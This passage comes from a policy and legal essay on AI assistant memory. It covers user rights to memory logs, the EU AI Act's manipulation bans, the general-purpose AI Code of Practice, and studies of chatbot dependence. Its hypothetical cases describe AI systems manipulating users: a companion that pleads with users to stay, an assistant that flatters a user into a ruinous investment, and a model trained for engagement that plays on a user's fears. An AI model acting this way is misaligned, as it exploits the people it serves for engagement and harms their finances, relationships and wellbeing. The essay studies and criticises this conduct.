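The experiments support the claim that profiles shape answers, at least in many models. A company whose assistant behaves like Claude 4.6 Opus could object that its users would gain nothing from an expensive right to test for an effect of 0.3 points. But an average near zero can hide increases in agreement for some users and decreases for others. A profile might also change advice without making the assistant more agreeable. An entry about fear of failure, for example, could make it more cautious. A company with good results could meet much of the demand by publishing them.

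Users cannot see how a profile affects an answer, since even the list of sources is incomplete and gives them no alternative answer to compare. The usual objection is that they would never look. Most participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment did not find the memory page, and most people Dash and colleagues studied had never given ChatGPT an instruction about memory. The design is partly at fault, and a button next to the answer would be easier to find than a page in the settings.

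A right can also be useful when few people exercise it. Dash and colleagues, like Zaman and Hoque, had data to study only because some users obtained and donated their histories. Most ChatGPT users will never do this, but they can benefit from what researchers learned.

Existing rights give people in the EU much of their stored data, but not a comparison of answers produced with and without a particular memory entry. Companies might object that the way memory steers an answer is a trade secret. That would be a fair objection if users demanded the software that selects memories or the hidden instructions around them, but a second answer without one entry is only more of what the product already gives users. A competitor could run thousands of comparisons to work out how memories are selected, but it can already do much of that with test accounts, as Jarin and colleagues did. A log of the entries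 behind each answer would reveal somewhat more, though a company could list the entries without disclosing how it ranked them.

The most doubtful premise is that disclosure would help. Models' explanations of their answers are often unreliable. If Ana asks the model why it told her to stay in her job, it will produce plausible reasons that may have nothing to do with how it arrived at the advice. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that any record of what happened to a user's data should come from the system, not from the model. A log meets that requirement because ordinary software can write it when it adds an entry to the model's input. A paired test measures the effect of an entry without asking the model for reasons. From the log and the test, Ana would learn that the entry was present and how often answers to the same question change when it is removed, but not why she received one particular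 reply.

Disclosure could also do harm. A complete profile in a single file would be valuable to a thief, a stalker or a jealous partner who got into Ana's account. Hiding the profile protects her only partly, since anyone logged in as Ana can read her old conversations or question the assistant about her. But a file is quicker to take, and it can still be shared after she changes her password. That is a reason to treat inspection and export differently. Ana could inspect entries and run comparisons inside the product, while an export could require a fresh identity check, a delay and a notice to her other devices.

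Outside experts, to whom some would leave all this, can find defects that no single user would have found, as Jarin and colleagues did, and a regulator could commission the same tests every year. Such audits would work well for checking deletion, which should work the same way for everyone. But Ana could not learn from them whether her own entry was fair or how it affected the advice she got. The argument is therefore strongest for a right to a log of use and to comparisons on request, which take few resources when few people ask. It is weaker for a right to a complete file on demand, which adds more risk and helps answer fewer of the five questions.

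### Editing histories, consent and portability

Brcic asks for more than this in some respects and less in others. He would have companies tell users what a memory contains, how the company uses it and how it has changed. Companies would also have to get consent before collecting memories, let users alter or delete them at will, and make the whole memory portable to other providers. He does not ask for a comparison of answers. He classes these measures as quick fixes that could be in place within a year, although he also lists standards for storing and exchanging memories as work still to do.

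The editing history would help Ana most. It would show when the entry about failure appeared, whether the system later reworded it, and its wording in March. An auditor would need that information to reconstruct the conditions in which the assistant gave its advice. But a full history would preserve the words that Ana wanted the company to erase. The company could instead record only that she deleted an entry and when, but then no one could test older answers.

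Brcic wants memory to be off until the user turns it on, and the Future of Privacy Forum also recommends opt-in consent that users can withdraw. This would protect people who have never noticed the feature, but it would do less for someone who turned it on to avoid repeating her diet in every conversation. The system would still store entries about her health and her fears that she never requested. Asking for consent to each entry would solve that problem, but people tire of prompts and start to approve them without reading.

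Portability, by contrast, would make it easier to switch assistants. Brcic worries that an assistant with years of memories becomes too hard to leave, because a new one would have to learn everything again. Letting users move their profiles would go further than the GDPR, whose right to portability probably excludes inferences. But any mistakes in the profile would move too. If Ana's next assistant imported the statement that she fears failure without the conversation behind it, the statement would be even harder to check. A portable format would be more useful for audits if every entry had to include its date and source, since independent software could then examine profiles from any company.

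### Remembering less in the first place

All of Brcic's short-term proposals except the consent rule deal with memories that already exist. Xu and colleagues address what an assistant should never store. They used the cases in their survey to draw up 15 categories of information that people want kept out of memory. These include health and money, but also negative self-image, conflicts with colleagues or friends, and traumatic events. In their prototype, users choose categories once, and software then keeps any conversation in those categories out of memory. The assistant can still use the information to answer at the time.

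In the experiment with 15 people, 12 found it easier to understand what this system would remember than what an ordinary memory feature would. They also rated it as more usable and trustworthy, but the study did not show a significant reduction in mental effort. All the participants had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so they were a receptive audience, and each used the prototype for only about an hour.

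The approach depends on software recognising the categories. On 1,300 test messages, the small model in the prototype caught 82% of the labels that human reviewers had applied, and about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. The best large model caught 94%, with a similar share of wrong labels. Users lose some personalisation when a label is wrong, and the loss can be large because the prototype excludes whole conversations. One participant pointed out that a long conversation may contain months of useful context around one sensitive remark.

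Dash and colleagues propose intervening even earlier, before the user sends a message. Their tool suggests less personal wording, such as a general question about strategies for quitting cannabis in place of a statement about needing to quit. In a test on 36 messages, a model rated nearly all the new versions as revealing less about the user. The tool would suit factual questions better than the conversations in which Ana talks through her day, which would make little sense without the details about her.

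Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest limiting how an assistant uses a profile instead of what it stores. The assistant could keep the profile but leave it out when a user needs factual correction or honest disagreement. Ana would still get restaurant suggestions that suit her diet, but the assistant would give her career advice without using the note on failure. The company would have to decide which questions call for disagreement, and users couldn't check those decisions without a log.

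Some companies already exclude certain topics from memory. According to Xu and colleagues, Anthropic introduced a setting in August 2026 that keeps topics such as health, religion and politics out of Claude's memory, but its public description does not mention emotional vulnerability or negative self-image. A rule based on Xu and colleagues' categories would probably have stopped the system from saving Ana's entry, whereas Anthropic's published list might not have. Under Brcic's proposals, the system could have saved the entry as soon as she agreed to use memory, and she could have looked up its history afterwards. Successful exclusion would spare her that work, but if the software missed a sensitive remark, she would need a way to find the entry and test its effects.

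## When psychological harm counts under the EU AI Act

Ana's assistant falls outside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Article 5 applies to every AI system, including general-purpose ones. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation and deception that lead to significant harm, and Article 5(1)(b) bans the harmful exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Authorities can fine a company that breaches either up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the bans cover psychological harm that builds up over months, Brcic is wrong to say the Act does not address it.

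The wording of the bans leaves much to interpretation. The most detailed official reading is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). These guidelines, like the later ones on Article 50, do not bind the courts.

### What the two bans require

A company breaches Article 5(1)(a) if it sells, puts into service or uses an AI system in the EU and all of these conditions are met:

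- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, which means that they appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made;
- this causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

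There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban as originally proposed covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. Manipulative and deceptive techniques were added after amendments from the European Parliament. Without that addition, the ban would hardly affect chatbots, because users can read everything a chatbot writes to them.

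The Commission describes manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. One example is a system that uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages aimed at them. An assistant with a long memory would be well equipped to do this. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. According to Recital 29, the paragraph of the Act's preamble that explains both bans, a technique can be unlawful even if people know about it, provided they cannot control or resist it. A company therefore can't rely on the Article 50 notice alone.

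The ban can apply even if nobody at the company intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission notes that a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training text, or from training in which people rate its answers and it gets better ratings by manipulating them. The ban does not cover "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

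An authority normally decides whether a technique distorts behaviour by asking how it would affect an average member of the group concerned, a test borrowed from consumer law. This test works badly for personalised systems, because a reply that plays on Ana's fear of failure might leave most people unmoved. The Commission accepts that an authority may instead look at the effect on the specific individual when manipulation is highly tailored.

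Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability resulting from a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation", such as extreme poverty, whatever technique they use. An authority must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because people in these groups are presumed to be less able to protect themselves. The Commission excludes loneliness on the ground that anyone may experience it. A company that exploits an adult's loneliness can therefore breach only Article 5(1)(a), which has extra conditions, even though lonely adults are obvious customers for companion chatbots.

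### Harm that builds up slowly

Both bans cover psychological as well as physical harm, including harm that builds up over time (Recital 29). The Commission writes that psychological harm is particularly significant because it may accumulate without being immediately apparent and have lasting consequences, but concedes that it is harder to measure. An authority can act before the harm happens. For addiction-like behaviour, for example, the Commission says the timing of the harm should not matter if the harm is reasonably likely.

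Whether harm is "significant" depends on its severity, the cumulative effect of repeated actions, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and how long the harm lasts or whether it can be reversed. Short-lived effects count for less unless they recur often. A trivial effect on many people is not enough, because the Commission says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. An assistant that made ten million people very slightly lonelier would probably not meet this condition.

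The guidelines give two examples of companion chatbots. The first, which is likely to be unlawful, uses human-like features and emotional cues to influence its users' feelings and opinions. It makes them emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with potential harms that include suicidal behaviour. The second, which is lawful, also has a human-like design, responds to emotion and gets people to use it more, but it does nothing else manipulative that is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

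The two products might look identical in a demonstration. To tell which one it had built, a company would need to know what happened to its users as well as how the product was designed.

The Commission is stricter about children. It warns that a system that simulates human emotional responses can foster unhealthy attachment in a child, distort the child's understanding of real relationships and hold back social skills such as empathy. It recommends precaution where the risk to a child is uncertain.

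Companies can defend themselves mainly by showing that they could not reasonably have foreseen the harm, or that they took appropriate steps to prevent it. Harm from causes outside the system does not count if the company could neither foresee nor control those causes. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the provider knows nothing about.

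### A companion that pleads

Jonas, a hypothetical 35-year-old, talks to a companion chatbot every night. Whenever he says goodbye, it replies that it will be miserable without him and begs him to stay. This is probably a manipulative technique, because it works through guilt, and arguably a deceptive one if nothing supports the claim that the chatbot will be miserable. The company might answer that nobody designed the pleading and that it emerged in training because it prolongs conversations. That answer would not help much, because a reply that appears at every goodbye is hard to call incidental.

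It is less clear whether the pleading distorts his behaviour enough and does enough harm. If Jonas stays ten minutes longer and then goes to bed, the chatbot has influenced him only slightly and done him no significant harm. If after a year he sleeps four hours a night, has lost his job and still can't stop, the ban very likely applies. An authority could step in earlier if it had good evidence that such an outcome was likely.

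If Jonas were 14, Article 5(1)(b) could apply, and the authority would not need to prove that the pleading impaired his ability to make an informed decision.

The milder adult version might still break another law if the chatbot sends Jonas pleading messages when he tries to cancel a paid subscription. EU rules on unfair commercial practices cover conduct likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction, and, as the Commission points out, they don't require significant harm.

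### An assistant that flatters

Pavel, another invented user, asks a general-purpose assistant whether he should put €40,000, most of his savings, into a friend's restaurant. The assistant calls the plan bold and tells him he has a rare instinct for business. He invests the money and loses all of it.

The harm in this case is easy to show, because losing most of one's savings is severe and simple to measure. Showing that the flattery was a manipulative technique is harder. Researchers have found that many models agree with users too readily, and that a stored profile can make this worse. Training on people's ratings is a plausible cause, which brings the case close to the Commission's description of a model that learns to manipulate its raters. But the company could reply that the flattery was incidental, that it had tested for excessive agreement and reduced it, and that it had warned users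 not to rely on the assistant for financial advice.

Causation is also a problem, because the ban requires a decision that Pavel would not otherwise have made. A paired test could show that the assistant would have been more critical without his profile, but not that he would have listened, since he may have made up his mind before he opened the app.

The case against the company would be much stronger if it earned money from the investment. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency through advertisements and push them into seriously harmful financial decisions. If a system were designed that way, an authority could rely on its objective instead of having to infer manipulation from its effects.

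### Ana, and replies that are each harmless

Ana's case does not meet the first condition, because no single reply contains a manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission allows authorities to add up harm over time, but it does not suggest that they can treat a series of individually harmless replies as a technique.

The other conditions are doubtful too. Ana has started calling her friends less often. This is more a change of habit than a decision, although the Commission reads the ban as covering behaviour as well as decisions. Losing several friendships could be significant harm if it lasted, but something else in her life may explain the loss, and the company could argue that the exclusion of outside causes applies. Article 5(1)(b) does not help her, because she is an adult with no relevant disability or social disadvantage, and loneliness is not one of the vulnerabilities it lists.

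An investigation could still change this assessment. Suppose the company had trained the assistant to maximise the time people spend with it, and the assistant had learned to bring up Ana's fear of failure whenever she mentioned going out. Every reply might sound kind, but the pattern would resemble the Commission's example of messages tailored to personal data. An investigator could find the pattern only by comparing many replies with the saved entries behind them. If the company does not log when its system uses each entry, the manipulation ban is harder to enforce, so the audit gap makes the monitoring gap worse.

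If there is no such pattern, it seems right that Article 5 does not apply. The assistant would have done nothing that could fairly be called manipulation, and banning it would punish the company for offering something useful to Ana while she was seeing less of her friends. But something may still have gone wrong in her life that the company should know about.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

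The Act also requires companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" these models may pose, meaning risks on a scale that affects the EU as a whole. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these legal duties.

The Act's rules for models with systemic risk cover few companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and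 urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones. These rules don't cover a companion app that runs on a small model of its own. If the app runs on one of the largest models, the duties fall on the model's developer, not the app's operator.

Providers that sign the Code must always assess four risks, which concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and "harmful manipulation". The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at either the public on a large scale or people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition emphasises influence that occurs over several turns of conversation and that people cannot reasonably detect.

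On its natural reading, the definition does not cover unintended dependence on a personalised assistant, although some of its wording seems to fit one. "Strategic" and "targeting" describe an influence campaign, and there is no strategy or target if millions of people come to depend on an assistant that nobody designed to have this effect. The harms the Commission lists are also to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

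Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They have to consider several examples, including risk to "public mental health", which is the Code's best basis for examining dependence. A company that identified dependence as a systemic risk would have to estimate how likely and how severe the harm was and monitor it after release. The Commission suggests methods including user feedback, support for academic studies, and interviews or surveys on a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups. Signatories could not leave out the memory feature, because they must take account of the software around a model and monitor the model within their own products.

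But a company can avoid all this when it identifies its systemic risks. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. People became attached to Replika years ago, when its technology was far weaker than today's, so a company could argue that dependence is not specific to the most advanced models. However, an assistant that remembers a user's life in detail and converses fluently for hours may create a stronger attachment than older chatbots could. The Code also treats a large number of users as a possible source of risk, and signatories accept that precaution matters most where data are too poor for a full assessment. A cautious company could therefore reasonably list dependence as a systemic risk, but another could leave it off and defend that choice to the AI Office.

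Signatories also have to report serious incidents. A company that learns or reasonably suspects that its model has led to serious harm to someone's mental health must send an initial report within 15 days. This rule is much easier to apply to a suicide attempt after a disturbing conversation than to a year of gradual withdrawal, where it would be hard to say when the incident took place or when the company became aware of it.

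### Are rights and product safety the wrong foundation?

Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, thinks the problem lies in EU law's overall approach to AI, not just in the wording of particular articles. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), Wu argues that EU law treats AI partly as a matter of individual rights and partly as one of product safety, and that both approaches suit companion AI badly. Wu uses "companion AI" to mean human-like systems that give emotional support over long periods, which is close to how Ana uses her assistant.

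Wu identifies three mismatches. The first is between rights-based reasoning and relational harm, which arises from a relationship over time. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) describes how such relationships form when memory, the mirroring of users' emotions, human-like design and constant availability combine to make contact persistent. None of these features violates anyone's rights by itself. The second mismatch is between vulnerability as a fixed trait and vulnerability that emerges during use. Under Article 5(1)(b), for example, someone who was secure and sociable when they installed an app may be neither a year later and still belong to none of the protected groups. The third is between product law and the continuous oversight that long-term care would need.

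This last criticism is a little too strong if aimed at the Act as a whole. Article 5 covers the use of a system as well as its sale, and signatories of the Code must keep assessing their models after release. The Commission notes that a separate EU law, the General Product Safety Regulation, requires consumer products to be safe in foreseeable use, and that this includes risks to mental health. It is less clear whether the Regulation covers chatbots in practice. In a statement from TU Dresden (2025), the legal scholar Mindy Nunez Duffourc says that human-like AI characters are "slipping through the gaps" in product safety rules. According to the statement, a few simple prompts can turn a general-purpose assistant into such a character.

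Wu's remedy is a duty of care that begins when a user is in serious need and falls mainly on the company operating the application. Courts and regulators would develop it through existing fundamental rights and safety standards, so the EU would not have to pass a new ban. The duty would help Jonas once he had lost his job, but it would help Ana less because her need is not obviously serious. An operator could also recognise need early only by examining intimate conversations, which many users would resent.

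In *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, Boine (2025) argues that the manipulation ban rests on mistaken assumptions about human rationality and free will, and so misses many manipulative practices. AI companions are one of the thesis's case studies. The Commission's guidelines provide some evidence for this view, because they separate persuasion from manipulation largely by whether people know how a system is trying to influence them and can weigh the information for themselves. That test may miss cases like Jonas's, since he may know exactly what his chatbot is doing and still stay up until three.

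EU law answers part of Boine's criticism. Recital 29 covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, and the Court of Justice held in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. But Boine's criticism still applies to habits. A test built around informed decisions is an awkward way to assess them, because people seldom decide to become dependent on something.

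A third criticism concerns harm spread across a population. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that EU law looks for identifiable harm to individuals and so misses the combined effect of many design choices that are each lawful. The Commission's insistence on significant harm to each individual supports this reading. The Board asks for consistent use of the existing bans and more capacity to identify risks and obtain data, rather than new legislation. This seems sensible given how little anyone has measured so far.

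### Why the threshold is high

The first argument for leaving the bans as they are is that a company breaching Article 5 faces the Act's highest fines and is barred from offering the system in that form. The Commission concludes that authorities should read the bans narrowly.

A lower threshold would also cover much ordinary kindness and persuasion. A good friend notices when someone feels low, chooses words to suit them and sometimes talks them out of a decision. An assistant that did the same for a grieving user would be using personal information and emotional language to change behaviour. If that were enough for a violation, companies would make their assistants colder, and people who find comfort in them would lose it. The Commission would even allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit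 outweighs it.

This is a convincing defence of the threshold for a ban, but it does not rule out weaker requirements below it. A duty to find out how long-term users are doing would leave Ana's assistant on the market and would not require anyone to decide that it had manipulated her.

### What is left of the monitoring gap

Brcic's statement that the Act does "not address" long-term psychological effects is wrong if taken literally. It is more defensible if it means that nobody has to track them. The provisions differ in what they prohibit and in what they require a company to find out.

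| Provision | Could it cover slow psychological harm? | Must a company look for the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Yes, if a manipulative or deceptive technique causes it | Not expressly, though it should prevent harm it can foresee |
| Article 5(1)(b) | Yes, for children and other listed groups | Not expressly, though it should prevent harm it can foresee |
| Code: harmful manipulation | Only as part of strategic influence | Yes, but it looks for that influence |
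| Code: other systemic risks | Yes, as a risk to public mental health | Yes, once it has identified the risk as systemic |
| Code: serious incidents | Possibly, if the harm is serious and linked to the model | It must keep track of serious incidents and report them |

The Act's general duties to monitor systems after release and report serious incidents, in Articles 72 and 73, apply only to high-risk systems. That leaves the Act's bans to cover psychological harm from most assistants and companions, and applying the bans requires evidence. The Commission tells authorities to judge a technique's likely effects from existing scientific knowledge and available information about the system's real-life impact. Someone must first produce that information, and according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, Europe lacks systematic information on how widely people use generative AI in ways that bear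 on mental health, which products dominate, who uses them and what harm they may do.

The Article 5 bans are hard to enforce when nobody has measured a system's long-term effects on its users. The company can then say that it did not foresee their dependence. The test is what it could reasonably have foreseen, so ignorance is not a complete excuse, but an authority would still have to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Running a careful study may give the authority its best evidence against the company. Unless the law requires such studies or protects companies that carry them out, the high fines for breaching Article 5 give cautious lawyers a reason to advise against them.

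## What dependence on an assistant means, and what studies have found

To show that a chatbot has made its users dependent, an authority would need a definition of dependence and a way to measure it. Researchers have several of each, and most of their experiments have lasted a month or less.

### Attachment, reliance, dependence and lost skills

Attachment is an emotional bond with a chatbot that a person feels close to and would miss. Reliance is counting on a system to do a job, such as translating a letter. Dependence is continued use that a person finds hard to reduce and that impairs their life or displaces things they value. Skill loss happens when people leave a task to a machine for so long that they can no longer do it as well alone.

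Leila, an invented example, is a blind programmer who uses a screen reader, software that reads out the text on a screen. She uses it nine hours a day, would find it very hard to use less, and would lose her job without it. She is not dependent in the sense used here, because the software harms nothing in her life and displaces nothing she values. She would still score as a severe case on a questionnaire that covered only how often she used it and how upset she would be to lose it.

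Marta, also invented, is 74 and has talked to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening since her husband died. It comforts her, and she would grieve if the company shut it down. She still sings in a choir and has lunch with her daughter on Sundays. Marta is attached but not dependent. She would become dependent if she began missing choir practices she wanted to attend, and tried to shorten her evenings with the chatbot but couldn't.

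Her attachment is still risky, because the company can change or withdraw the product. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on loneliness and language models, describes research in which Replika users reported intense feelings of loss after the company abruptly altered or ended the relationship.

Ana is harder to classify. She relies on her assistant and is probably attached to it. She also calls her friends less often, so it may have displaced something she values. But she has never tried to use it less, so nobody knows whether she would find that hard. She would learn more about this from a fortnight without the assistant than from reading her 40 saved entries. She began by asking for help with work emails and may no longer be able to write a difficult one alone, which would be a loss even if her evening conversations do her no harm.

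A person can also benefit from a chatbot while being dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* summarises a study of companion users by Liu and colleagues, who identified a group of "satisfied dependents". These people reported less loneliness than others but scored higher on problematic use. In a trial that measured only loneliness, they would count as successes.

Skill loss needs separate tests, because people may not notice it. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that prolonged help from AI can weaken people's ability to work independently in some settings. It also describes "belief offloading", in which people partly rely on an AI system to judge what is true. The paper is conceptual and contains no new data. The main trials of chatbots have measured feelings and social life, so they cannot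 show whether users became worse at writing or making decisions.

### What the questionnaires can and cannot show

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab define emotional well-being by four outcomes: loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. They measure each outcome with a questionnaire, and other research teams use some of the same questionnaires.

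| Outcome | What the questionnaire asks about | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | How often people feel left out or lack companionship | Why they feel this way |
| Socialising | How many relatives and friends they hear from at least monthly, can confide in or could ask for help | How often they talk to each one |
| Emotional dependence | Need for the other party and distress without it, adapted from research on human relationships | Whether the bond does any harm |
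| Problematic use | Signs of compulsive use of ChatGPT | Whether another problem is driving the use |

The Lubben scale, a questionnaire about socialising, would probably not detect the change in Ana's life because it counts the people she is in touch with, not how often they talk. If she used to call four friends every week and now calls each of them once a month, her answers would stay the same.

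All four questionnaires rely on self-report. Someone having a bad month may rate themselves as lonelier and their chatbot use as more worrying, which creates a correlation between the two even if neither affects the other. There is also no agreed clinical diagnosis of chatbot dependence, so researchers can report that one group scored higher than another but cannot easily say how many people are dependent.

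### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT every day and sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned some participants to personal conversations and some to impersonal ones, and let the rest choose their topics. Four of the 11 authors worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

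In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the researchers reported that voice had some advantages over text, which faded with heavy use. In their October revision, they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), who review the trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* before presenting their own, describe these associations as small.

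News coverage concentrated on the link between heavy use and loneliness, but the trial cannot show that heavy use caused loneliness, because Fang and colleagues randomly assigned only the voice and the topic, and participants decided how long to talk. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely. Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.

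Such a link could arise even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, as long as lonely people liked them more. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that 40% of them use a chatbot heavily, compared with 10% of the other 800. There are then 160 heavy users, of whom 80 (50%) are lonely, and 840 light users, of whom 120 (about 14%) are lonely.

Loneliness and heavy use could also each increase the other, or something else, such as a divorce or a new night shift, could cause both. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it cannot remove the influence of something that happened in the second week.

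Fang and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's memory, so their trial provides no evidence on whether remembering users changes a chatbot's effect on them.

### A month with and without memory

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did vary a chatbot's memory in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, research that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with the University of Oxford. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of those who began the conversations, 91% stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

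The researchers randomised three features separately. The first was how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. They controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They could set its strength, $\lambda$, anywhere from −1, which made the chatbot cold and formal, to +1, which made it joke, express emotions and claim to have had experiences of its own. The second was the topic, either personal matters or UK policy.

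The third was memory. For about half the participants, another model summarised earlier conversations, covering the person's circumstances, preferences and emotions, and software added these summaries to the chatbot's instructions. Commercial assistants work similarly. For everyone else, the chatbot started afresh each day.

On scales from 0 to 100, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored about 10 points higher on feeling understood than people with a relationship-avoiding one, and 6 points higher on sadness when the week's conversations ended. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The effects on attachment were strongest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, $\lambda = 0.5$. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 would have a $\lambda$ of about 0.3, so ordinary products may be fairly close to the level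 that creates the most attachment.

Participants found the relationship-seeking chatbot 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues use a distinction from addiction research between "liking" something and "wanting" it. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more but liking it less over the month, which they treat as a possible early sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters.

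That pattern falls well short of dependence. "Wanting" here meant agreeing with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Marta would probably agree with the statement too. The researchers did not test whether anyone found it hard to stop or had neglected something they valued. Their measure of reliance also includes acting on the chatbot's advice, which may be sensible.

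The relationship-seeking manner had no measurable effect on mental health. For a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, the estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The interval rules out all but very small average effects over a month, good or bad. People felt slightly better just after talking to the warmer chatbot, but this benefit also faded.

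The topic mattered a little more. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy, by 7 points after one week and 10 after four, and their emotional health at the end was 0.06 standard deviations worse. The people who discussed policy ended the month in better emotional health than the group with a single session, while those who discussed personal matters did about as well as that group, so the difference may reflect a missed benefit more than direct harm. The comparison with the single-session group is weaker because the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

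Memory had surprisingly little effect, although participants noticed it. Asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among those whose chatbot did not. Memory did not change how much people liked the chatbot, how helpful they found it, or their emotional and social health. It shifted their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3 points, whereas the relationship-seeking manner shifted it by more than 14. Memory also made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious.

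One reason, Kirk and colleagues suggest, is that a warm manner can apparently make people feel that a chatbot knows them, and real memory adds little to that feeling. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model rated it as 13 points more personalised. Over a month, the chatbot's personality mattered much more than personalisation did, which is evidence against Brcic's assumption that heavy personalisation is itself the main psychological danger.

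The trial cannot answer the question for someone like Ana, though. Its chatbot could remember at most 20 short conversations, compared with about 240 evenings in her case. Participants also followed a fixed schedule and received £12 an hour, so the trial could not test whether memory makes people return more often or stay longer. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that tailored answers and notifications can have this effect. If memory harms people mainly by increasing their use, a trial that holds use nearly constant will not detect the harm.

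Other studies that include memory show less about its effects. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot once a week for a month, and the researchers gave it the earlier conversations as context. They did not vary this, so they could not separate the effect of memory from the effect of getting used to the chatbot.

Memory might also affect people through the advice they receive, which questionnaires on loneliness would not capture directly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models that give personal advice, describes earlier experiments on sycophantic advice. In one, such advice made people less inclined to act for the benefit of others. In another, exposure over time affected people's satisfaction with their social lives. Stored profiles can make some models more sycophantic, so memory could plausibly harm a friendship, for instance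 if an assistant that knows Ana well keeps taking her side in arguments. The studies described here do not test the whole sequence from stored profile to sycophantic advice to harmed friendship.

### Benefits, and trials that found no effect

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues ran experiments comparing AI companions with other common technological remedies for loneliness and with control conditions. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the companions reduced loneliness more than these alternatives, and about as much as interaction with another person. The longest experiment lasted a week, so the finding is compatible with the fading appeal that Kirk and colleagues observed over a month. It supports the idea that a lonely person may feel better soon after talking to a chatbot, but provides little evidence about effects a year later.

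Guingrich and Graziano ran a longer trial and found no significant effect on social health or relationships. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The control group also had a daily task on a screen, so the researchers could separate the effect of the companion from that of having something to do. With fewer than a hundred people in each group, they could easily have missed a small effect.

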